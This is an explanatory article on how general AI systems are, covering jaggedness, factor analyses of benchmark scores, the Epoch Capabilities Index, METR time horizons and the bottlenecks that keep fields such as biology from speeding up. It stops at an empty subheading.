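# How general AI systems are, and which fields they can speed up

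## What it means for an AI system to be general, and for a field to speed up

In 2026, artificial intelligence (AI) systems settled famous open problems in mathematics. OpenAI announced solutions to ten at once, days before the mathematician Gowers (2026) wrote *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*. Laboratory scientists gained much less. In September, Hall reported in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that drug discovery and experimental biology had not sped up nearly as much.

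Two things could explain the contrast. AI might be good at mathematics and much worse at biology, in which case its abilities are narrower than the news from mathematics suggests. Or it might be good at both, but biology depends on cell cultures, animals and patients, which reasoning can't speed up. Better training could fix the first problem but would do little about the second, so it matters which explanation is right. Telling them apart requires a few defined terms.

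### Breadth and level

A *domain* is a field of work or research, such as mathematics, law or molecular biology. The *generality* of an AI system is the number of domains in which it performs well, regardless of how well it does in its best one. An average score across domains doesn't show this number. Suppose two systems take tests in five domains, and each score is the percentage of working professionals in that domain whom the system beats.

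| Domain | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 95 | 62 |
| Programming | 95 | 60 |
| Law | 40 | 58 |
| Molecular biology | 35 | 61 |
| History | 35 | 59 |
| Average | 60 | 60 |

If performing well means beating the median professional, A performs well in two domains and B in all five. If it means reaching the top tenth of professionals, A still performs well in two domains but B in none, which makes A the more general system. A claim about generality therefore needs to specify the standard of performance. Being more general also doesn't necessarily make a system more useful to any one field. A might prove theorems that no one has been able to prove, while B does unremarkable work in all five domains, though it works fast and a laboratory can run a thousand copies of it.

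*Jaggedness* is how much a system's abilities vary across tasks that people find about equally hard. System A is jagged and B is nearly smooth. Jaggedness also occurs within a single domain. Gowers doubted that AI was yet better than all humans at every aspect of mathematics, because a system that capable, working at a machine's speed, would have produced far more results.

### How developers train a language model

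Most of these systems are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes how they are trained in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*. The model is trained on an enormous amount of text from web pages, books and video transcripts. It receives a stretch of this text with the next word missing and returns a probability for every word in its vocabulary. A separate program compares that output with the actual next word, then adjusts the model's parameters (the strengths of the connections inside it) to make that word more probable. OpenAI's GPT-3 had about 175 billion parameters. The model does this same task on text about every subject people write about, so one set of parameters has to handle proofs, contracts and laboratory protocols.

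Further training makes this text predictor useful to people. Human workers compare several answers to the same request and pick the best, and developers train the model on those choices. Where a machine can check the answer, developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever produced the attempts that passed. A procedure that can easily and reliably check whether an answer is right, such as a proof checker or a suite of software tests, is called a *verifier*. Mathematics and programming have many verifiers, but nobody has one for judging whether a new drug will help a patient.

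A *specialised model* serves one kind of task. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, for example, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids, but it cannot draft a grant application. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) inventoried more than 2,600 specialised models and found that scientists use them for prediction, simulation and generating data, and use language models for analysis, coding and writing, with little overlap between the two sets of tasks.

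The boundary between general and specialised systems is less clear in practice. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes language models that run inside a layer of software, often called a harness, which gives them memory and lets them call on specialised models. A laboratory using such a system has access to a skill that the language model itself never learned. The model with its tools can therefore differ in generality from the model alone.

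Breadth that comes from training on text from many domains also differs from *transfer*, which is improvement in one domain from training in another. A model may answer legal questions well because its training text included a lot of law, or because ways of reasoning it learned from mathematics carry over to legal argument. A test score in law doesn't show which is the cause, but only transfer can help much in a domain with little text and few checkable exercises.

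### Where the distinctions came from

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet distinguished skill at a task from how efficiently a system learns new skills. He argued that developers can reach almost any level of skill at a task by supplying enough training data or building in enough prior knowledge, so a high score is weak evidence of how a system would handle an unfamiliar task. In the standard example, a person who plays chess well must have learned it using abilities that help with many other tasks, but a chess program can play well without those abilities.

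Chollet then graded systems by how far they can go beyond what they were prepared for. Local generalisation is the ability to handle new examples of a known task, as when an image classifier sorts pictures of cats and dogs that were not in its training data. Broad generalisation covers a whole category of tasks, including situations the makers did not foresee. A car that could drive itself anywhere would have it. Extreme generalisation covers entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones, and Chollet reserved the word "generality" for this ability within the range of human experience. This standard is stricter than counting domains, because a system could perform well in fifty domains after ample training in each and still fail to generalise to a new one.

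To measure the stricter kind, Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles that require little beyond the knowledge people are born with. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of rival definitions, points out that the benchmark may end up measuring aptitude at one class of puzzle. Definitions based only on performance can instead be so loose that existing systems meet them trivially.

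*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, proposed the best-known definition by performance. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means roughly an AI system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. The paper rates systems on performance and classes them as narrow or general. Performance is measured against adults who have the relevant skill. A "Competent" system reaches the 50th percentile, an "Expert" one the 90th, and a "Virtuoso" one the 99th. A general system earns a level by reaching it on *most* cognitive tasks. If the five domains in the table were the only cognitive tasks, B would count as Competent and A would not, despite its mathematical ability.

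In September 2023 Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and its rivals as "Emerging", one level below "Competent", although they considered them Competent at short essays and simple coding. They also argued that a system should be judged by what it can do, whether or not anyone has deployed it. This separates a system's ability from its effect on the world, which is important when assessing how much AI speeds up whole fields.

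A grid with two values for breadth cannot distinguish a system that masters ten domains from one that masters a hundred. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) instead proposed five levels of generality. The survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains that these levels depend on the number and diversity of tasks a system has mastered. Measuring generality in this much detail requires finer tests, which are still missing. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a successor to the 2023 framework, finds that existing tests do not cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people.

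The word "jagged" entered the discussion through a study of management consultants, released as a working paper in September 2023 and published in a journal in March 2026. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) gave realistic assignments to 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. They randomly assigned participants to work without AI, with OpenAI's GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. On 18 tasks of a kind that GPT-4 handled well, such as generating and presenting product ideas, participants with AI completed 12.2 percent more tasks, worked 25.1 percent faster and produced better work than those without it.

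Another assignment, a brand strategy case, required participants to reconcile a spreadsheet with hints buried in interview notes. GPT-4 made them less accurate. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) reports that 84.5 percent of the consultants without AI reached the right answer, compared with 70.6 percent of those with GPT-4 and 60 percent of those who had also received the introduction. GPT-4 processed the numbers correctly but missed the hints, and consultants accepted its wrong conclusion.

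The "jagged frontier" is the line between these two kinds of task. It is jagged because tasks that seem similarly difficult fall on either side of it. The researchers chose the strategy case because they expected GPT-4 to fail at it, so their experiment shows that such tasks existed in ordinary consulting work in 2023, but not how common they were. The experiment also measured people who used AI, so part of the damage came from misplaced trust.

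Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, turned the metaphor into a number. For each task, take the model's score *x*, subtract the human average *μ* and divide by the standard deviation *σ* of human scores:

z = (x − μ) / σ

The result, *z*, is the number of standard deviations by which the model scores above or below people. Capping *z*, for example at 3 in either direction, keeps one vastly superhuman skill from outweighing the rest. The jaggedness index *J* is the standard deviation of the *z* values across all tasks. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a *z* of 1.99 on a mathematics competition and −1.02 on Chollet's puzzles, which gives a *J* of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, did better on both tasks, with values of 2.29 and 0.47, and was more even across them, with a *J* of 0.91.

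This calculation only illustrates the method, since two tasks are far too few to characterise a model. A low index also doesn't mean that a system is good, because one that is equally bad at everything scores zero. Morris and colleagues add that reinforcement learning with a verifier may increase jaggedness, because it improves the model on specific goals.

### Three reasons a field may not speed up

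*Acceleration* of a field is a rise in the rate at which it produces validated results. Saving time on single tasks is not enough. The scientists surveyed by Codreanu and colleagues estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, yet 41 percent of them said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) warn that gains in only some research tasks may do little for overall progress if other essential tasks remain bottlenecks, which limit the pace of the whole process however fast the other tasks become.

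A field may be slow to speed up because the model lacks the ability to help. Some knowledge was never written down. Google DeepMind gives the example of getting a cell line to grow, a skill that scientists learn through years of practice and failure. In other cases, the right data don't exist. 季 (2026), in *当数学堡垒被攻克，其他学科能否迎来AI突破时刻？*, reports that the Stanford researcher Kejun Ying, speaking at a panel in Shanghai, compared current measurements of gene activity in single cells to knowing only how often each letter occurs in a book. Even a very large model would struggle to work out the plot from that. AlphaFold had better data, because the coordinates of a protein's atoms reflect its structure, and scientists had already collected a great many of them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) likewise observes that the clearest breakthroughs cluster in fields with strong existing data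 infrastructure.

A model can also be able to do a task when people can't easily check or use its output. Formal rules are enough to check a mathematical proof, but Hall explains that checking a predicted protein function requires making the protein and testing it in a living system. Even checks done at a desk take up some of the time AI saves. Among scientists who save time with AI, 89 percent spend more than a tenth of the saved time checking its outputs, and 46 percent spend more than a quarter. Mathematics has a mild form of this problem too. Thang Luong, who leads work on AI-generated proofs at Google DeepMind, expects "proof indigestion", with results arriving faster than people can review them.

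Finally, factors other than thinking may limit how fast a field moves. Cells take time to grow, trials need patients, and a new plant needs permits. Qian Cheng, a materials researcher on the Shanghai panel, said getting from theoretical design to industrial production often takes decades. Automated laboratories remove some of the delay, but the Stanford data scientist James Zou told Hall that they mostly handle certain chemistry experiments, and that work with animals is much harder to automate.

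Strictly speaking, a system's generality is limited only by the abilities it lacks, not by outside constraints such as slow experiments. Even a system with perfect command of biology would have to wait six months for the results of a six-month experiment. In practice, the distinction is less clear in two cases. Missing data weaken a model, but the data may be missing because the field's instruments cannot yet measure what the model needs. Greater ability can also reduce the waiting, because a laboratory doesn't need to run an experiment if a model can predict the outcome reliably enough.

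### One drug project, step by step

Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, the scarring that leads to 1.4 million deaths from cirrhosis a year. According to Google DeepMind, Peltz chose two candidates using the literature and his decades of expertise, and Co-Scientist, the company's system of cooperating language-model agents, chose three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs showed any benefit, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked fibrosis and promoted the regeneration of liver cells. Five drugs are a small sample, and the account comes from the company that built the system, but a lack of ability evidently did not hold the project back at this step.

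An AI system can draw on a large published literature when it chooses among known drugs, but it could well fail when asked which dose will work in patients who have a second disease. That answer depends on a chain of causes that runs from molecule to cell to organ to person, and Ying and the other biologists in Shanghai described the data on the middle of that chain as largely blank. A wrong answer might come from a weakness that better training would fix. It might equally come from a lack of measurements, in which case every model would get it wrong.

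When an AI system makes many more suggestions, checking them becomes the obstacle. A laboratory can manage to test five drugs. If Co-Scientist had proposed five hundred, fifty of them excellent, the laboratory would have had no easy way to find those fifty, and they would have waited to be tested along with the rest.

Even if both difficulties disappeared, so that the first candidate was right and everyone had good reason to believe it, regulators would still want a trial, the trial would have to recruit patients, and scar tissue would take time to recede. If, hypothetically, choosing the drug takes one year and testing it takes nine, an AI system that chose in an afternoon would cut the total from ten years to about nine. It could shorten the testing only indirectly, for instance by picking drugs with larger effects, which show up in smaller trials, or by rejecting candidates that would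 otherwise fail late in the trials.

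## Statistical studies of benchmark scores: one ability or many?

If AI models have general abilities, a model that outperforms others at mathematics should usually outperform them at programming and biology too. Testers can check this because they run the same models on dozens of benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with fixed scoring rules.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measured how similarly pairs of benchmarks rank the same models. It used rank correlation, which is 1 when two benchmarks give the same order, 0 when the two orders are unrelated, and −1 when one order reverses the other. The median correlation was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category (mathematics, coding, reasoning or "other") and 0.68 for two in different categories. A model's rank on one coding test therefore predicts its rank on a mathematics test almost as well as it predicts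 its rank on another coding test.

The wide range of model release dates inflates these figures. One of the benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank the newer of those two higher. Rankings can differ more between benchmarks when all the models were released within a few months of each other.

### Principal component analysis

Forty benchmarks form 780 pairs, too many correlations to read one at a time. Principal component analysis (PCA) condenses them.

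Suppose models are tested on two benchmarks, one in mathematics and one in coding, and the scores on each are rescaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. (Variance measures how widely scores spread around their average.) Each model can then be plotted as a point, with its mathematics score on one axis and its coding score on the other. If the scores correlate, the points form a long, thin cloud along the diagonal. The first principal component is the direction in which the cloud is longest, and a model's position along it is a weighted sum of its two scores. The second component is at right angles to the first and captures the remaining spread. More benchmarks add more dimensions, and each new component is the weighted sum of scores that captures the most remaining variance.

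A simple case shows how correlations turn into a dominant component. Suppose *n* benchmarks all correlate with one another at *r*. Each has a variance of 1, so the total variance is *n*. No benchmark differs from the others, so the first component gives them all the same weight. PCA requires the squares of the weights to add up to 1, which makes each weight 1/√n. The variance of the weighted sum is then

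(1/n) × [n + n(n − 1)r] = 1 + (n − 1)r

and its share of the total is

[1 + (n − 1)r] / n

If ten benchmarks all correlate with each other at 0.68, the first principal component explains 7.12/10, or about 71 percent, of the variance, and the other nine explain 3.2 percent each. If the ten benchmarks were uncorrelated, every component would explain 10 percent. With only two benchmarks correlated at 0.68, the first component would explain 84 percent, so a high percentage is weaker evidence of a single ability when a study uses few benchmarks.

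Psychologists have argued about such components for more than a century. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that a single "general intelligence", or *g*, was the cause. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the first component typically explains 40 to 60 percent of the variance in human test scores. It separates this well-established pattern from the disputed claim that one mental capacity causes it. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson proposed instead that each test draws on many small abilities, and that two tests correlate because they share some of them. Both explanations predict a *general factor*, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests.

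A general factor differs from generality, which is the number of domains in which a system performs well. Suppose every model scored exactly 40 points lower in law than in mathematics. The two tests would correlate perfectly, and one component would explain all the variation between models, even though every model was much worse at law. Principal component analysis can show that the same models lead on most tests, but it can't detect a weakness that all models share, because rescaling the scores removes differences between the tests' averages.

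### How much one component explains

Greg Burnham applied PCA to Epoch AI's collection of benchmark scores in Epoch's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, written after Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025. Burnham kept benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and estimated each missing score from the five most similar models. The first component explained about half the variance. It gave fairly even positive weights to benchmarks as different as PhD-level science questions, competition mathematics and software repair.

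Statisticians use parallel analysis to decide whether a smaller component is meaningful, comparing it with the components of a same-sized table of random numbers. Burnham's second component was borderline by this standard, and the rest looked like noise. The second component gave positive weight to tests in which a model operates a computer or completes office tasks, and negative weight to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. Burnham named it "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while the five lowest all came from OpenAI.

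The first component is larger on a more uniform set of scores. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used a public leaderboard, as of 6 July 2026, on which one operator runs every model in the same way. Zhu kept the 96 configurations (each a model at one setting for how much it reasons) that had scores on all 12 benchmarks. The average correlation was 0.79, from which the formula above predicts a first component of about 81 percent. The actual figure was 79.4 percent.

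Four of those benchmarks imitate paid work, such as professional assignments or customer service at a bank. Zhu wanted to know whether they measure something that academic tests miss, and set four hypotheses before analysing the data. Three of the hypotheses concern *factor analysis*, a method related to PCA that analyses only the variance each benchmark shares with others, called the *common variance*.

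| Hypothesis | Required result | Actual result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factor dominates | More than 50% of common variance | 74.5% | Supported |
| The factor partly reflects release dates | Dates explain at least 30% of the factor, and removing their effect lowers its share by at least 15 points | 50.5%, and a drop of 14.9 points | First part supported, second part failed |
| Work benchmarks have a factor of their own | A separate factor after removing the effect of dates | Only one factor passed parallel analysis | Failed |
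| Several factors predict work scores better than a simple average does | A clear improvement overall, and on most of the four benchmarks | Clear overall and on three of the four | Supported |

The second hypothesis narrowly missed, but the uncertainty in the result matters more. The data are compatible with anything from a rise of 5 points to a drop of 33, and the estimated drop grew to 24 points when Zhu counted each model only once. Zhu tested the fourth hypothesis by hiding one work benchmark at a time and predicting its scores from the other eleven. A simple average explained 77 percent of the variance, and using three factors raised that only slightly, to 81 percent. The eight academic benchmarks showed a similar gain, so the extra information was not specific to paid work. The advantage of using three factors also disappeared when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees,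 although those fitted the data less well.

Studies of more models find the same general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found it across 10 benchmarks and 156 models. Zhu cites an analysis by Ilić and Gignac of 591 models on 12 tests, in which the average correlation between tests was 0.73.

Researchers disagree more about how many further factors there are. Burnell and colleagues found three across 29 models and 27 tasks, while Maimon and colleagues found eight across 60 models and 44 benchmarks. Zhu points out that the count depends on the rule for when to stop adding factors, as well as on the data. Parallel analysis keeps few factors, especially in small samples. Maimon and colleagues used a more lenient rule, which keeps any factor that explains more variance than a single benchmark does. Studies that use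 different rules can therefore arrive at counts of one and eight without contradicting each other.

### Has the general factor weakened?

Krakauer asked whether the general factor has changed as developers' methods changed. The data cover 14 benchmarks and 39 models released from 2019 to 2025, but more than half of the scores are missing. Only 19 models had scores on all five of the main benchmarks, which test general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, short programming tasks and PhD-level science. Among these 19 models, the first component explained 90 percent of the variance in scores on the five benchmarks.

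To remove the effect of time, Krakauer fitted a straight line through each benchmark's scores by release date and kept only each model's distance above or below the line. These distances were still correlated across benchmarks, at 0.71 on average, and the first component still explained 77 percent of the variance. Models that were better at mathematics than expected for their release date were therefore usually better than expected at the other subjects too.

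Krakauer also compared models within short periods. The first component explained 92 percent of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77 percent among those released in the following six months. Krakauer attributes this decline to specialisation. In the first period, laboratories all took much the same approach, using larger models and more data. They later diverged, for instance by training some models for code.

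Each of those percentages comes from only seven models, a small sample for a claim about an industry. The decline could also have occurred because the best models were approaching the maximum score on some older benchmarks by 2024. When most models score between 85 and 95 percent, small quirks of wording or scoring can change their order and lower the correlations, even if the underlying abilities are as closely linked as before. For models released after September 2024, the first component explained only 64 percent of the variance on a set of four benchmarks, but that period contained four models, too few for parallel analysis. Krakauer therefore calls the appearance of a second dimension suggestive.

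The argument that abilities trade off against each other is weaker. After removing the first component, Krakauer found that the remaining scores mostly correlated negatively, and concluded that knowledge trades off against code, and simple arithmetic against advanced mathematics. But when a component weights five benchmarks about equally, each model's remainders add up to roughly zero, so a positive remainder on one benchmark requires negative ones on others. The average correlation Krakauer measured, −0.24, is close to the −0.25 expected from five sets of such remainders even if improving one ability did not weaken another.

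The exceptions were two pairs that still correlated positively, competition mathematics with PhD-level science and school arithmetic with short programming tasks. These pairs may share abilities beyond the general factor, but 19 models are too few to be sure.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A general factor makes it reasonable to summarise a model in one number, but no model has a score on every benchmark. Developers stop running old benchmarks once they become too easy, and the newest benchmarks did not exist when older models came out. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) handles these gaps by linking benchmarks through models that have scores on more than one. It uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

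The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, it gives each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent on it. The benchmark's slope sets how fast the score changes around that point as capability changes. Epoch gives the example of WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, Chollet's set of puzzles, which both have a difficulty of 145.4.

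| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

ARC-AGI separates models near its own difficulty more sharply, while WeirdML still gives useful information about models well above or below it.

Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using a Bayesian method that gives a range of plausible values for each quantity as well as a best estimate. The index includes only models with at least four scores that are neither very high nor very low. The scale has no natural units, so Epoch defines it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150.

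The ECI formula gives each model a single capability value, so it assumes that capability has one dimension and can't prove it. Burnham's finding that a model's ECI closely predicts its actual scores supports the assumption. But Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialised model can get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own domain. Developers can also train for particular benchmarks, which makes a model look more capable than it is.

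Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics (Math-ECI) and software engineering (SWE-ECI) to show where a model's strengths lie. Epoch's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the calculation keeps the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general index, then re-estimates each model's capability using only the scores from one domain. A model with a general ECI of 155 and a Math-ECI of 160 does as well on mathematics as a typical model with a general ECI of 160.

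Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that in autumn 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest general ECI at 166, two points above Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra also had a record Math-ECI of 170. Fable scored higher on software engineering, with 167 to Astra's 164.

These gaps are small compared with the pace of progress. Epoch AI calculates that the best ECI has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, Fable's lead in software equals about two and a half months of progress. That lead is also about as large as the uncertainty in a single score. The 90 percent interval for the earlier Claude Fable 5, for example, ran from 159.3 to 165.8. Scores also change as Epoch adds data. GPT-5.6 Sol had an ECI of 161 in a table Epoch compiled in the summer and 162 in Lee's comparison.

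Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (May 2026) found that most generations of Claude did better on software engineering, and worse on mathematics, than their general ECI implied. The gap in mathematics may have been closing, since the mathematics scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within a point of their general ECI.

Epoch's domain indices show which models are relatively strong in each domain. They can't show whether AI is improving faster at mathematics than at software, because Epoch rescales both indices to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. They would look much the same if every model had improved quickly at mathematics and barely at all at software.

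A high ECI doesn't guarantee good work in a job, either. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models, including the two at the top of the index, met Epoch's standard for its own employees.

### Adding people to the comparison

All of these studies compare models with other models, so they estimate how hard tasks are for AI, which can differ from how hard they are for people. Most people solve nearly all of the ARC-AGI puzzles but score near chance on PhD-level science questions, and many models do the reverse, so no single scale of difficulty can fit both groups.

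A version of the ECI from August 2026 therefore gives each test-taker four abilities instead of one and includes groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts. The four abilities correspond roughly to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, long computer tasks, and older question-and-answer tests. The best models were ahead of every human group in scientific knowledge and reasoning. On the puzzles they were probably ahead of the average person but not the experts, and on the computer tasks they were about level with skilled generalists.

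The four axes are less certain than the contrast that motivated them. Only 6 percent of the possible scores existed, and when the researchers fitted the model without further assumptions, repeated runs produced different axes. To get a stable answer, they had to assume that experts are at least as good as skilled generalists at every ability, and that new releases in a model family tend to improve on old ones. Even so, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently. A high score on the science axis also depends more on recall across a whole field than on doing research.

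Still, the comparison reveals jaggedness that a general factor hides. If every model is strong on science questions and weak on visual puzzles, the models will still rank in a similar order on both, and the imbalance will be visible only in comparison with another kind of test-taker. Existing benchmarks also consist almost entirely of tasks that a computer can present and score. A correlation between mathematics and coding scores is little evidence that the same models would also be the best at keeping a cell culture alive.

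### "Deep" and "contingent" worlds

Burnham offers two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that seem unrelated. Developers can raise only that ability, and raising it makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities and developers have to work on each one, which they do because customers want models that can do many things.

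Some advances in AI have been limited to one task, while others have extended to many. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players at Go but could do nothing else. Early language models, trained only to predict the next word, overtook specialised systems on one language task after another.

Benchmark scores alone can't easily be used to tell whether models have one general ability or many separate ones. For example, a developer might release one model a year and test each in mathematics and law.

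| Year | Mathematics score | Law score | Mathematics, relative to trend | Law, relative to trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 17 | +4 | −3 |
| 2 | 28 | 36 | −2 | +6 |
| 3 | 36 | 40 | −4 | 0 |
| 4 | 48 | 44 | −2 | −6 |
| 5 | 64 | 63 | +4 | +3 |

These scores correlate at 0.93, and the first component explains 97 percent of their variance, but they could have arisen in either a contingent or a deep world. In a contingent world, one team might have prepared mathematics exercises and another legal ones, each adding about ten points a year without helping the other. In a deep world, a single ability might have grown by ten points a year, with small peculiarities of each test pushing the scores up or down.

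The last two columns suggest that we can tell the worlds apart by removing the trend. In this example the correlation then falls to exactly zero, as it should if the teams' successes and failures were unrelated. But in real scores, Krakauer's correlations still averaged 0.71 after the same correction, and the first factor in Zhu's data still accounted for about 60 percent of the common variance.

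That favours the deep world less than it seems, because developers differ in more than their release dates. Suppose two companies release models on the same day and one has ten times the budget. The richer company can buy more mathematics and legal exercises, so its model leads in both domains even if practice in one does nothing for the other. The same goes for better engineers, more computing power and cleaner data. Zhu describes a study by Kearns that removed the effect of model size instead of release date. The average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so size accounted for some of it but far from all. A shared ability could explain the rest, but so could a good laboratory's other advantages.

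Burnham leans slightly towards the contingent world because of "Claudiness". Anthropic concentrated on coding and on agents that carry out tasks with software, and its models became excellent at those without becoming exceptional at advanced mathematics. If there were only one ability, a company could not have produced models with that profile. Burnham considers this weak evidence, and the second component was only borderline. Claude later narrowed its gap in mathematics, but that doesn't settle the question, since Anthropic could have trained it more on mathematics or the work on code could have begun to help.

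Burnham finds developers' spending more telling. They pay heavily for specialised training data, including practice environments built for particular industries, which would be strange if any training improved everything. But this spending is still compatible with a good deal of transfer, because a company might buy legal exercises to improve a model's legal work and find that its medical work improves too. The truth could also lie between the two worlds, with training in one domain helping neighbouring domains a lot and distant ones hardly at all.

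### What would tell the two worlds apart

The worlds would differ if a developer stopped funding one of the abilities. If the imaginary company spent its whole budget on mathematics in year six, its law score would keep rising in a deep world and stay near 63 in a contingent one. Controlled training experiments can test this directly, but commercial benchmark scores can't, because no large developer neglects a popular subject as an experiment.

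Burnham suggests instead building a benchmark of an unusual skill that developers have already neglected. A researcher would make sure that models had not seen the questions or close copies of them in training, then check whether scores follow the general factor. The models with the highest ECI should do best in a deep world, but there would be much less reason to expect this in a contingent world, because developers would not have worked on the skill.

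It is hard to know what is unusual for a model. Developers don't publish their training data, which may cover many obscure subjects. A test based on the rules of a forgotten card game seems unusual to a person, but a model's training may have included old books about the game and practice on hundreds of similar ones. If the best models did well, a sceptic could still reply that their training had included something similar.

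Publicity adds a bias in the opposite direction. Burnham suspects that benchmarks attract more attention when leading models do badly on them. If twenty researchers each invent an odd test and the general factor predicts the results of nineteen, the twentieth may become the best known. A survey of well-known odd benchmarks would then make abilities look more separate than they are. Developers can also start training for a well-known test, which spoils it for later use.

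Haznitrama and colleagues came fairly close to Burnham's proposal by giving models three tests that psychologists use to examine patients. In the first, the model searches boxes for hidden tokens and has to avoid reopening those already known to be empty. In the second, it sorts cards by a rule that changes without warning, and has to work out the new rule from its mistakes. The third is a set of abstract pattern puzzles. The researchers report that scores on these tests correlate positively with scores on standard benchmarks but also reflect abilities that the benchmarks don't measure.

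Such a result is hard to interpret. GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 on an image-only version of the box task, and 0.99 when the researchers added a text description containing no new information. People averaged 0.98 when they could see their earlier moves. GPT-5 could evidently do the reasoning but had trouble using what was in the picture. A low score on the image version would therefore lower the correlation with other benchmarks without showing that the ability to search systematically is separate from general ability. The study also tested only ten models on these tasks, and the tasks are decades old, so descriptions of them have had plenty of time to enter training data.

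The pace of research in different fields depends heavily on which world is closer to the truth. In a deep world, a laboratory studying a rare plant disease would benefit from the money developers spend on mathematics and code, while in a contingent world it would have to wait until someone paid to train models on plant diseases. Burnham expects models to keep improving in all areas even in a contingent world, because developers have the money and methods to train on an enormous range of tasks, but only for as long as growth and investment fund the training.

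## Tests of the same models on different kinds of work

A correlation between benchmarks can't reveal a weakness that all models share. To find one, testers have to give the same model several kinds of work and compare the results on a common scale. Percentages make a poor scale because 60 percent on a hard chemistry exam is a greater achievement than 60 percent on an easy law exam. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do without human help, instead uses the time people take to do the work.

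### How to estimate a time horizon

A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model several times on the same tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures:

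p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here *p* is the chance that the model succeeds, *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's horizon (the task length at which *p* is 50 percent), and *β* sets how quickly *p* falls as tasks get longer. Each doubling of *t* divides the odds of success by e^β, which is about 1.8 when *β* is 0.6, the average for METR's own tasks. At that value of *β*, a model with a one-hour horizon would do as follows.

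| Time a person needs | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 77% |
| 30 minutes | 65% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 2 hours | 35% |
| 4 hours | 23% |

This model reaches 80 percent only on tasks of about 12 minutes or less.

A one-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people an hour, and models are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. A model succeeds on about half of the tasks at its horizon on average, but its chances vary widely from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third and had mixed results on the rest. Even within software, then, a task's length leaves out much of what makes it hard for a model.

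METR's own tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* extended the comparison to nine existing benchmarks, including science questions, mathematics contests, desktop computer tasks and self-driving. For some of these benchmarks, METR had only each model's overall percentage score, which wasn't enough to estimate both *h* and *β*, so it assumed that *β* was 0.6 and looked for the horizon that would produce that score.

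That assumption can change the estimated horizon considerably. On a benchmark with equal numbers of 15-minute, one-hour and four-hour tasks, a score of 50 percent gives a horizon of one hour whatever *β* is. A score of 80 percent gives nearly seven hours if *β* is 0.6, but about four hours if it is really 1.2. METR found an error of this kind on a competitive programming benchmark, where the shortcut overstated how fast horizons were growing. The cross-domain figures are best read as order-of-magnitude estimates.

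### Similar growth from very different levels

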